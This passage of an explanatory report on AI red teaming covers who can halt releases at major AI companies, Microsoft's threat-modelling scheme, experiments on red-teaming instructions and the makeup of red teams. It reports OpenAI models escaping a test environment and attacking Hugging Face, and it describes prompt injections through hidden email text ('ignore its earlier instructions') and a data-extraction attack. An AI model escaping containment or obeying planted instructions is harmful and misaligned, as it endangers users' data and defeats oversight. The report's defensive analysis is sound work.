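The case is weaker still for the red team. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit earlier red teaming at the company, but they attribute the team's growth to more capable AI systems, which created new kinds of risk, and to Microsoft's investment in AI, which produced many more products to test. They mention Bing Chat as the start of a period in which Microsoft connected language models to other software, but they don't mention its strange behaviour in long conversations. This omission doesn't prove that the failures had no effect, because companies have reasons to leave embarrassments out of their own histories.

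### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, is more explicit about who makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose better ones.

The group has access to evidence, but its role is advisory. The decision then goes to the chief executive or someone they designate. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

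The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, is the check on the chief executive. Under the framework, it can demand information and reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, added that the committee could delay a major release until the company resolved any safety concerns. This gives the committee a formal veto, but directors who don't work on the models every day depend heavily on what managers tell them, so the right to demand information may matter as much as the veto.

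Much of this system is meant to prevent catastrophes. The framework tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks, and in improving AI itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot, or a fake nude of a classmate, falls far below that. Other rules and teams have to address such harms, and an advisory group with a mandate for catastrophic risk is unlikely to spend much time on them.

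The *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes OpenAI's response teams, which investigate safety incidents, contain them and look for the root cause. The first sign of an incident may come from the company's own monitoring, a customer's support ticket, a regulator or the press.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI gave lower-ranking staff more power to halt activity. Its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring software now alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

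Under that rule, the default is to stop, whereas a launch normally goes ahead unless somebody senior objects. The rule covers training and running models inside the company, but not releasing them. OpenAI has also added a check before the launch decision. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaved as intended before employees could use it.

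### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams while it was adding these controls. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in under two years.

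Safety staff who work closely with researchers hear about new models early and can influence how the company trains them. But one executive is now responsible for both research progress and the checks on it, and may have to choose between them when a deadline approaches.

The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with separate people responsible for biology and for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on the Financial Times report. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

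OpenAI denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article without first asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

Constantin and OpenAI both describe specialists in charge of separate subjects, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Constantin worries that no single team has the whole picture any more. OpenAI's answer partly addresses this, since Jain receives all the reports.

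Under the original 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the preparedness team was responsible for research, testing and forecasting, and for combining the results in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Somebody may still combine them, but it is unclear who. The spokesperson's quoted statement does not mention a head of preparedness, a post that the *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed as recently as that May.

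Public evidence suggests that the team's work and people remained, so "disbanded" may be too strong. But if the team no longer works as one unit, the claim that it was not disbanded is hard to accept at face value. A model with moderate skill in biology and great skill in hacking would test the new arrangement well, because each specialist might notice only the danger in their own field.

### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

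Google DeepMind's 2025 reports on its Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team run to inform decisions about release. The developers learn the broad findings but don't see the test prompts, which makes it harder to train a model just to pass the tests. Google also has an AI red team within its security organisation.

In 2025, the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was part of the policy division, which separated it somewhat from the people training the models and placed it close to those who brief governments. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder who also led the company's scientific work, so the same person was responsible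 for advancing the research and for helping decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that built generative AI products. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At xAI, managers made such decisions and reportedly disregarded their staff's warnings.

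| Company | Who tests, and where they sit | Who decides or checks before release | Period described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Team, separate from product teams | Central pre-release review | 2025–26 |
| OpenAI | Safety teams under the vice-president of research and safety | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee can delay or reverse | 2025–26 |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluators outside the model's development team | Leaders, informed by those evaluations | 2025 |
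| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, in the policy division | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2024–25 |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | 2025 |
| xAI | A safety team of two or three | Managers, who reportedly ignored warnings | 2025 |

Companies often change these arrangements, so the older entries may be out of date. There is no good evidence that a red team in any of the six can block a release by itself. That may be reasonable, because red teamers almost always find a flaw, and a team that vetoed every flawed product would block almost every release. But it makes the independence of the person who decides on a release more important than the independence of the testers.

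### Whether failures produce lasting capacity

Microsoft's policy office and red team have lasted through several generations of products, and both have taken on more work. This makes Microsoft the best example for the view that failures leave companies permanently better prepared, though there is little evidence that a failure created either team. Microsoft did not keep all its teams of this kind, however. According to the newsletter Platformer, it laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles, in March 2023, as it was putting AI into its main products.

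The link between failure and response is much clearer at OpenAI, because the company states it. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some uses of its models in research, then strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring. It also stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and, as of mid-August, still had its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, an expense that suggests the company wanted to do more than look responsible. It is unclear whether the controls will last, since they were only months old by the end of 2026 and competitors' new models will make the expense harder to justify.

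OpenAI's history also supports the sceptics, who expect such bodies to be temporary or symbolic. In May 2024, OpenAI announced the board's safety committee and dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A new safety body may therefore add capacity or replace one the company has just closed.

A safety team can lose capacity when experienced people leave, even if the organisation chart stays the same. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week that February. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety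 researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the company's norms. Their open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They have an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders can't settle who is right about the policies. But the dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might be forbidden. The letter asks the company to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

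Whether a safety body has ever made its company lose business or delay work is a better guide than the number of committees. Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews meet this standard because they lost the company business, and OpenAI's pauses in training also meet it. xAI's response to Grok's antisemitic posts does not. The company removed the instructions responsible, but its safety team remained tiny for most of that year, and the sexualised images followed within six months.

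## Deciding which kinds of misuse to test for

A red team can't test for everything, so somebody has to turn the question "what could go wrong?" into a list that testers can work through in the time available. Usually that means naming possible harms, picking the most important ones, working out how each could come about, and writing instructions for the testers. If a harm is dropped from the list early, the team will probably find it only by luck.

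### Microsoft's scheme and the email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues set out the five parts that Microsoft's AI Red Team uses to describe every threat. The first is the system, meaning the model or application under test, and the second is the actor, the person the testers imitate. The third is tactics and techniques, which are the stages of an attack and the methods used at each stage. The team also records the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The fourth is the weakness that lets the attack work, and the fifth is the impact, or the harm that follows. Where possible, the team labels tactics and techniques with terms from two public catalogues of attacks, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional computing and MITRE ATLAS for AI.

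In one example, a scammer exploits an assistant that summarises a user's emails, without ever using the assistant himself. He sends the user an email with hidden text instructing the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant processes the hidden text along with everything else. It may follow the hidden instructions, because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are processing. If the user clicks the link, it might steal data or install harmful software.

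Splitting the threat up like this makes it easier to see what to test. The company can't stop scammers from sending emails, but it could remove hidden text, stop the assistant from showing links, or train the model to ignore such instructions. Testers can check each of these defences separately. They can also change one part of the threat at a time, for instance by making the actor a jealous colleague or having the hidden text ask the assistant to forward private messages.

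The actor can also mean no harm, because systems sometimes fail when nobody is attacking them, as Gemini did when it drew Vikings. *Farsight* (2024), a study of software that helps developers think about possible harms, collected examples for an email summariser, including the possibility that the summary might leave out a crucial part of the message. The table compares the scammer's attack with an invented accident of that kind.

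| Part of the scheme | A scammer's attack | A harmless user's accident |
|---|---|---|
| System | Email assistant | Email assistant |
| Actor | Scammer | Employee in a hurry |
| Tactics and techniques | Hides instructions in an email to the victim | None: asks for a summary of a long discussion |
| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with material to summarise | The model leaves out an important detail |
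| Impact | Stolen data or harmful software | A missed deadline |
| Possible test | Plant harmless hidden instructions and count how often the assistant obeys | Compare summaries with the original emails |

Practitioners seem to find it useful to identify possible attackers. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), they rated three methods of threat modelling, and the two they rated highest both covered possible attackers explicitly. This may have helped them work out who would exploit a given threat. The method they liked best also came with software and a catalogue of threats specific to generative AI. Participants asked for checklists and short training sessions as well. The ratings measure preference, and a different method might find more threats.

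### Working backwards from the impact

The impact comes last in Microsoft's scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it. They argue that this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks. The team decides which harm it is worried about, then works out how somebody could cause it. A team that starts from a clever jailbreak will learn where it works, but attackers may have no reason to use it there.

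To decide which impacts are plausible, Microsoft considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Larger models can often read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so an attacker may be able to disguise a request in it. A small model may not understand it at all, so testing for this attack would probably waste time. Microsoft also found that the larger models in its Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more helpful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. The risk also depends on where people use the system. An invented detail does no damage in a short story but could endanger someone in a summary of patient records.

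New model abilities can also create new harms to test for. Microsoft's team thought that the latest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. Existing benchmarks couldn't show what that meant for misuse, because they measure harms that somebody has already defined. So the testers acted as a scammer would. They persuaded a model to accept the aim of a scam, gave it information about persuasion, and connected it to speech software so it could talk with people. This showed that a scammer could build such a system from readily available tools. How many people would fall for it is a separate question that is harder to test ethically.

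A team that works backwards can start only from harms that someone has imagined. Ahmad and colleagues report that for exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them try what they like. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes answered by imitating the user's voice, which few people would have predicted. A team that plans its whole schedule around known harms leaves no time for such discoveries, so it makes sense to keep some testing unplanned.

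### How much of the system to test

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams define the system too narrowly. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which tests the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines everything around the model, including the data, the users and the organisation that builds it. Macro-level red teaming covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

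At the inception stage, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI, how adversaries might exploit the finished product, and what the product must never do. At the design stage, it considers how people might game the product or come to rely on it too much. Majumdar and colleagues object that many AI companies test only what they have already built, although red teaming began as a way of challenging plans. Lee Luda and Character.AI fit their argument. A review at the data stage could have caught the problem with Lee Luda, and a review at the design stage could have caught the one with Character.AI.

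In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then used planted instructions to make the application write a script that ran those functions, and extracted private user data. Testing the model alone might have shown that it followed instructions it should have ignored, but not that this exposed anyone's data.

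The idea that one exercise should cover the whole life of a product is less convincing. A team that has to examine the business case, the data, the staff's incentives and the model will overlap with the legal, privacy and product departments, and may examine each one superficially. Majumdar and colleagues partly answer this objection by dividing the work, with technical staff looking for flaws in the model, policy experts looking for conflicts with regulation, and domain specialists assessing real-world effects. They also accept that an organisation need not deal with every risk the team identifies. Still, a meeting about early questions, such as what a product must never do, takes only an afternoon, and the answers can guide the tests of the model months later.

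### Risks of what, to whom, posed by whom

For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues ask who or what poses which risks to whom, which is how they summarise a threat model. To identify the risks, OpenAI draws on early test results, past problems with its content rules and the expected uses of the product. It prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misleading images and biased depictions of people for the image generator DALL-E 3. In the sciences and cybersecurity, testers ask whether the model meaningfully changes the speed, accuracy or cost of a task, or the expertise it takes. This focuses the tests on what the model adds, since a chatbot that repeats what any textbook contains may add little danger.

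Testers can easily forget to ask who else might be harmed, because they interact with the system as users. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined real incidents and distinguished people who deliberately used a system from people who didn't. Harms to autonomy were the most common kind, and in all but one case they fell on people or organisations other than the user. For example, the women whose photographs strangers gave to Grok need not have used it themselves. Testers who judge a response only by its effect on the user will miss such victims.

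The last part of the question covers attackers, careless users and the model itself. OpenAI's staff usually answer all three parts first, because they see the early results, and outside testers then narrow or widen the areas of testing. This is practical, but outside testers often start from the company's idea of what matters as a result.

### How different people's lists of harms compare

Several studies have asked people outside AI companies what could go wrong. The largest considered here, *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 295 people in the United States from several ethnic and age groups. Participants read about two imaginary technologies, one similar to current generative AI and one five to ten years more advanced. Each person chose a use for one of them, then described the harm that misuse and poor performance might each cause.

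Of the answers about misuse or unintended consequences, 35.3% mentioned social or psychological effects, such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, 32.5% mentioned economic effects, and only 4.1% mentioned helping criminals. Physical harm appeared in 16.9% of these answers, compared with 29.8% of answers about poor performance. The same people listed different harms when the question changed, so a red team that asks only about malicious users may hear little about a medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose.

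Mun and colleagues compared these answers with a list of AI's social impacts drawn up by experts. The lay participants added distrust of AI and of institutions, and the worry that progress might stall. The experts more often named environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data. Some of this difference may come from the task rather than the people. The experts were considering AI in general, while each participant was considering one use, such as diagnosing illness or planning meals, and few people thinking about meal planning would think of data workers. GPT-4 also sorted about three-quarters of the answers into categories, and its agreement with human coders was moderate to substantial.

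Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) gave their groups more similar tasks in *Anticipating Impacts*, a study of AI in the news. They asked residents of EU countries to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI caused harm. After removing stories that were off topic or looked machine-written, they had 119 stories, with 35 by news consumers, 41 by people who had worked in writing or communications, and 43 by people in information technology.

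All three groups wrote about job losses and inaccurate news. Only the consumers raised mental harm or copyright, and only the technologists raised loss of control. One might have expected the professional writers to raise copyright, so it is risky to guess in advance who will think of what. However, with about 40 people in a group, one or two stories could account for a difference. Kieslich and colleagues had also told each group to write about a main character of its own kind, because people in a trial run found it hard to imagine unfamiliar characters. Red teams may well have the same difficulty when they imagine an attacker.

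Experts can add details that are hard to guess. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), 43 specialists attended workshops on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. Specialists in every field raised much the same general concerns, saying that generative AI let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that it took less skill to cause harm. A red team could use this to extend its list of actors beyond organised gangs to people who had never committed fraud and teenagers with "nudifying" apps, and its list of victims beyond celebrities to teachers and schoolchildren.

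One child-safety specialist described seeing realistic AI-generated images of a real victim who had been abused years earlier. The victim was an adult by then, and people in the field knew her face. A tester without that experience would see that the images were illegal but might not realise that they harmed a living person again. The study held only one workshop in each field, all in Google's offices, so it can't establish what experts in general think. But this example is good evidence that experience can change which harm a person recognises.

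None of these studies checked whether the harms on a longer or more varied list later occurred. Ranking the harms on a long list also requires judgement. *Farsight* collected 895 harms from 42 participants, some suggested by its software, and three raters scored each for likelihood and severity. For the danger that an email assistant might leak other users' messages, each rater gave a different likelihood score. Averaging such scores would hide the disagreement, which might be a reason to run the test.

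### The 2026 experiment on instructions

Once the team has chosen its harms, it has to tell the testers what to do. Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 comparison of six exercises, later worked with a different group to study whether the wording of these instructions affects how much harm an exercise finds (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*). Psychologists call it a framing effect when people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented.

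In a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, the instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some instructions were simply to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with very different instructions.

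For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three risk areas: harm to autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. The areas came from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which divides harms into nine types with more specific harms under each. The model also wrote each version at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

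Five sets, three areas and three levels of detail combine to make 45 versions of the instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and automatically refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Technical failures left 20,812 usable responses. Another model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. The attacking model, refinement method and scoring model stayed the same throughout.

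| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% narrow |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may set off a model's safety training. They compared Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's instructions, which already included examples, with three sets that didn't. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because they didn't test the same instructions with and without examples. One of the three sets without examples, Gray Swan's, came from a test of computer networks, so it may have produced weak attacks on chatbots for other reasons. The findings about definitions and length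 are also only correlations, and the statistical evidence was weaker for definitions than for examples.

The researchers deliberately varied the risk area and the level of detail, so the results for those two factors are more reliable. More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm. For psychological harm, the success rate was highest with the narrowest instructions, at 22.7%, and lowest with the middle ones, at 16.0%. But each area had only one narrower topic, and the one for autonomy was copyright. Moving from autonomy to copyright changes the subject as well as the level of detail, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

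To compare the importance of these choices, Feffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the odds of success, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the model has this form:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = a baseline + effects of detail, length, examples and definitions + adjustments for the risk area, the original instructions and the target model

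A typical change of risk area multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed to begin with, the first would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. In this experiment, the harm named in the instructions therefore mattered almost as much as the model under attack. But the experiment covered only three risk areas and five models from two families. The choice of model would probably have mattered more with a wider range of targets.

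Feffer and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of instructions when they write that these "strongly shape" the results of red teaming. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded, and adding the risk area, the original instructions and the target model raised this to about 10%. The wording of the instructions is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular attack will work. Low figures are common in predictions of single yes-or-no outcomes, though, and the differences between the averages can still matter to a team that runs thousands of attacks.

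All the attackers were AI models, although the original instructions were for people. Human testers have no safety training that would make them refuse to continue after reading a definition of harm, and they might use the definition to think of new attacks. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target, so they aren't peculiar to one small model, but no comparable experiment with people supports them.

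Using the success rate to choose instructions is also risky, because the judge's scores didn't separate mild harms from severe ones. Broad instructions may have done well partly by leading the attacker to easier and less serious requests. A team that kept rewriting its instructions to raise the rate could end up testing for the misuse the model is least protected against, even if that misuse wouldn't hurt anyone badly.

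### When a red team finds nothing

Feffer and colleagues conclude that when an exercise finds few harms, this is evidence about its instructions as well as about the model. In their data, 13.9% of attacks on one of the better-defended targets succeeded under broad instructions about physical harm, compared with 5.1% under narrower instructions about loss of life. Suppose two teams each make 20 independent attempts on that target, one team with each set of instructions. Both could honestly report that they had tested for physical harm, but the team with the broad instructions would find nothing about 5% of the time, and the other team about 35% of the time.

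More attempts would help with that problem, but not with harms that the instructions leave out. The garden shop's team could send its chatbot another 10,000 questions about cleaning products and still learn nothing about fraud. A team can reduce the risk of overlooking such harms by varying the instructions between testers. Google DeepMind's STAR method does this by generating instructions from combinations of features.

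Readers of a red-team report also need to know what the testers were told to do. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or describing features such as their length, risk area and use of examples if the exact wording might help attackers.

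## Choosing who is on a red team

Good instructions can't supply knowledge that nobody on the team has. The garden shop's team included a security tester and a chemist, but nobody who had investigated fraud, and everyone wrote to the chatbot in English. A more diverse team might still have had those gaps, because "diverse" can mean several things. Members may differ in professional expertise, skill at attacking AI systems, language and region, demographic identity, lived experience or political outlook. People often don't distinguish between these, although a team can vary in one respect without varying in any of the others.

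### How each kind of diversity might help

A new member may think of attacks that nobody else would try, or recognise harm in a response that the others would let through. Including them may also make the results more credible to outsiders. The examples in the table are plausible guesses, not measured effects.

| Kind of diversity | Thinking of attacks | Recognising harm | Making the result credible |
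|---|---|---|---|
| Professional expertise | A fraud investigator knows how scams unfold | A chemist can tell whether a recipe would work | Other specialists are more likely to accept the finding |
| Attack skill | A jailbreaker knows ways round a filter | Little help | If the team finds nothing, readers know it tried hard |
| Language and region | A Polish speaker can try requests in Polish | A local notices a regional slur | Supports a claim that the product is safe in that country |
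| Demographic identity | A Muslim tester may know which stereotypes to try | May notice an insult that others miss | Members of the group may trust the result more |
| Lived experience | Someone who has been stalked knows what a stalker would ask | Knows which details would put a victim in danger | Gives a warning more weight |
| Political outlook | A conservative and a socialist test different questions | Each notices a slant that the other finds neutral | Makes findings harder to dismiss as partisan |

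Professional expertise matters most when the answers are technical. Microsoft's red team uses language models to judge whether a response contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the models less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, so the team has called in specialists. Jailbreaking is a separate skill, and someone who can get a chatbot to describe how to make a poison may not know whether the method would work.

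Red teamers' judgements can also depend on their knowledge of a language, region or culture. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a researcher in South Korea who pointed out that "that's a good question" is an ordinary reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. Another participant, who worked in a foreign country, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from the law at home. Recruiting for ethnic variety won't necessarily bring in such knowledge. In *STAR* (2024), Google DeepMind's study of its own red-teaming method, about a quarter of the red teamers and annotators were Black, but all of them lived in the United States.

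A company that wants its red team to understand organised online harassment has to look for people who have been targets of it. Zoe Quinn, whom Microsoft's chatbot Tay insulted, had this knowledge from being a target. People often treat demographic identity as a sign of lived experience, but most women have not been targets of organised harassment, and some of the people who have may be men.

Political outlook gets the least attention. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI needs testers with diverse "worldviews", but do not include politics in their list of characteristics. A tester whose politics differed from the developers' might have raised early questions about Gemini's refusal to draw white people and Grok's instruction not to worry about offending the "politically correct". It is unknown whether such testers would find more problems.

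### The chance that somebody notices

A simple formula shows why one unusual member can be worth more than another good generalist. Call the chance that the first member finds a particular harm *p1*, the chance for the second *p2*, and so on up to *pn*. If the members work independently, the chance that all of them miss the harm is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

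1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

Suppose the shop's chatbot warns customers in English never to mix two cleaning products, but the Polish version recommends mixing them. A Polish speaker on the team has a 30% chance of spotting this, and anyone else has a 1% chance, perhaps by running an answer through translation software. A team of ten testers who don't speak Polish has a 10% chance of finding the error. Replacing one of them with a Polish speaker raises that to 36%.

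Replacing one of the ten generalists makes the team less likely to find another harm that only generalists can find. If each generalist has a 10% chance of finding it, the team's chance falls from 65% with ten generalists to 61% with nine.

| Polish speakers in a team of ten | Chance of finding the Polish harm | Chance of finding the generalists' harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 36% | 61% |
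| 2 | 55% | 57% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 0% |

Replacing one generalist with a Polish speaker raises the chance of finding a Polish-language harm by 26 percentage points, and replacing a second raises it by another 19. Each replacement lowers the chance of finding a general harm by about 4 points. If all the harms are equally serious, the first replacement is worthwhile as long as there are no more than six general harms for each Polish-language one. The team can add a Polish speaker without finding fewer general harms if that person is also a capable generalist, or if the shop can pay for an eleventh tester.

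The formula assumes that each tester's chance of finding a harm is independent of the others', which is usually too optimistic because people with the same training tend to try the same things. If the ten generalists all thought exactly alike, together they would find their harm 10% of the time, the same as one of them alone. Simulated testers that all run on one language model could well have this problem too.

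Each tester's chance of success also depends on two abilities, making the right request and recognising the harm in the answer. The Polish speaker's 0.3 might be a 0.6 chance of asking about those two products multiplied by a 0.5 chance of noticing the mistake. If the shop used software to translate its existing prompts into Polish, the speaker would only have to judge the answers, and the chance of success would rise to 0.5. Dividing the work this way can be cheaper than finding one person who is good at both.

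### Hong and Page's theorem

Some advocates of diversity go further and claim that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. They usually cite a 2004 paper by Hong and Page called *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In its example, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants and must hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random. The paper gives conditions under which the random group does better.

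In their model, a group searches a set of possible solutions, *X*, for the best one, *x\**. A function *V* gives every solution a value between 0 and 1, and only *x\** has the value 1. Each problem-solver is a rule, *φ*, that takes the search from a starting point *x* to a stopping point *φ(x)*. When one solver gets stuck, another can carry on from there. Hong and Page assume that:

- a solver never makes things worse, and can't improve on its own stopping point: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x);
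- no solver always succeeds: for every φ there is some x with φ(x) ≠ x\*;
- somebody can always move the search on: for every x other than x\* there is some φ with φ(x) ≠ x;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with a small example that has three solvers and four possible solutions, of which *d* is the best.

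| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If every starting point is equally likely, Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 and the others about 0.69. Two copies of Solver 1 still average 0.75, because both get stuck at *b*. Solvers 2 and 3 do worse alone, but together they average about 0.81, because Solver 3 can move the search from *a* to *b* and Solver 2 can then move it to *c*. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach *d*.

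The theorem concerns solvers drawn at random from such a population, with repeats allowed. With probability one, there are group sizes for which a random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger draw. In the proof, a large enough random group almost certainly includes every type of solver, so it never gets stuck short of *x\**. If the bigger draw is large enough, its best solvers are all copies of the single best one, so they get stuck wherever it does.

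The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that Hong and Page's theorem is obvious once the technicalities are removed. Suppose each face of a die stands for one of six solvers. A group picked by 50 throws will probably include all six, while the best 50 from 10,000 throws will all be copies of the top solver. The group with all six solvers unsurprisingly does better, but an employer can't pick the same applicant 50 times. Thompson also showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value.

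Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched 2,000 points on a circle for the highest value. Each solver had its own list of three step sizes. In the version with steps of up to 20, ten random solvers reached an average value of 96.08 and the ten best reached 93.52. The random solvers' lists also differed more from one another. Thompson reproduced the result but doubted that these differences caused it. She assembled groups whose lists differed as much as possible, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

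*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original interpretation against Thompson's criticism and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects her mathematical objections as wrong, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that she was right to stress randomisation. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. Romaniega removed the clones, among other changes, and proved a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

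Thompson is right that nobody can use the theorem to decide whom to hire. The example with three solvers still shows that a second copy of the best member adds nothing. A company that already has one excellent jailbreaker gains little from another who uses the same tricks. Ability matters too, because real red teamers differ in it much more than the solvers in Hong and Page's simulation did. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random sacrificed very little ability.

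Hong and Page were also writing about differences in how people approach problems, which they called functional diversity, and not about race or gender. They thought it plausible that identity influences how people think, but warned that groups whose members have different identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust.

### Real dissent and the devil's advocate

A red team is supposed to disagree with the people who built the product. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if critics believe their own arguments, and described two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

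In the first, participants who all favoured a low award in a personal injury case discussed the amount by computer with other group members, whose messages were scripted. In some groups everybody agreed. In others, one member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases. Participants who faced sincere dissent came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

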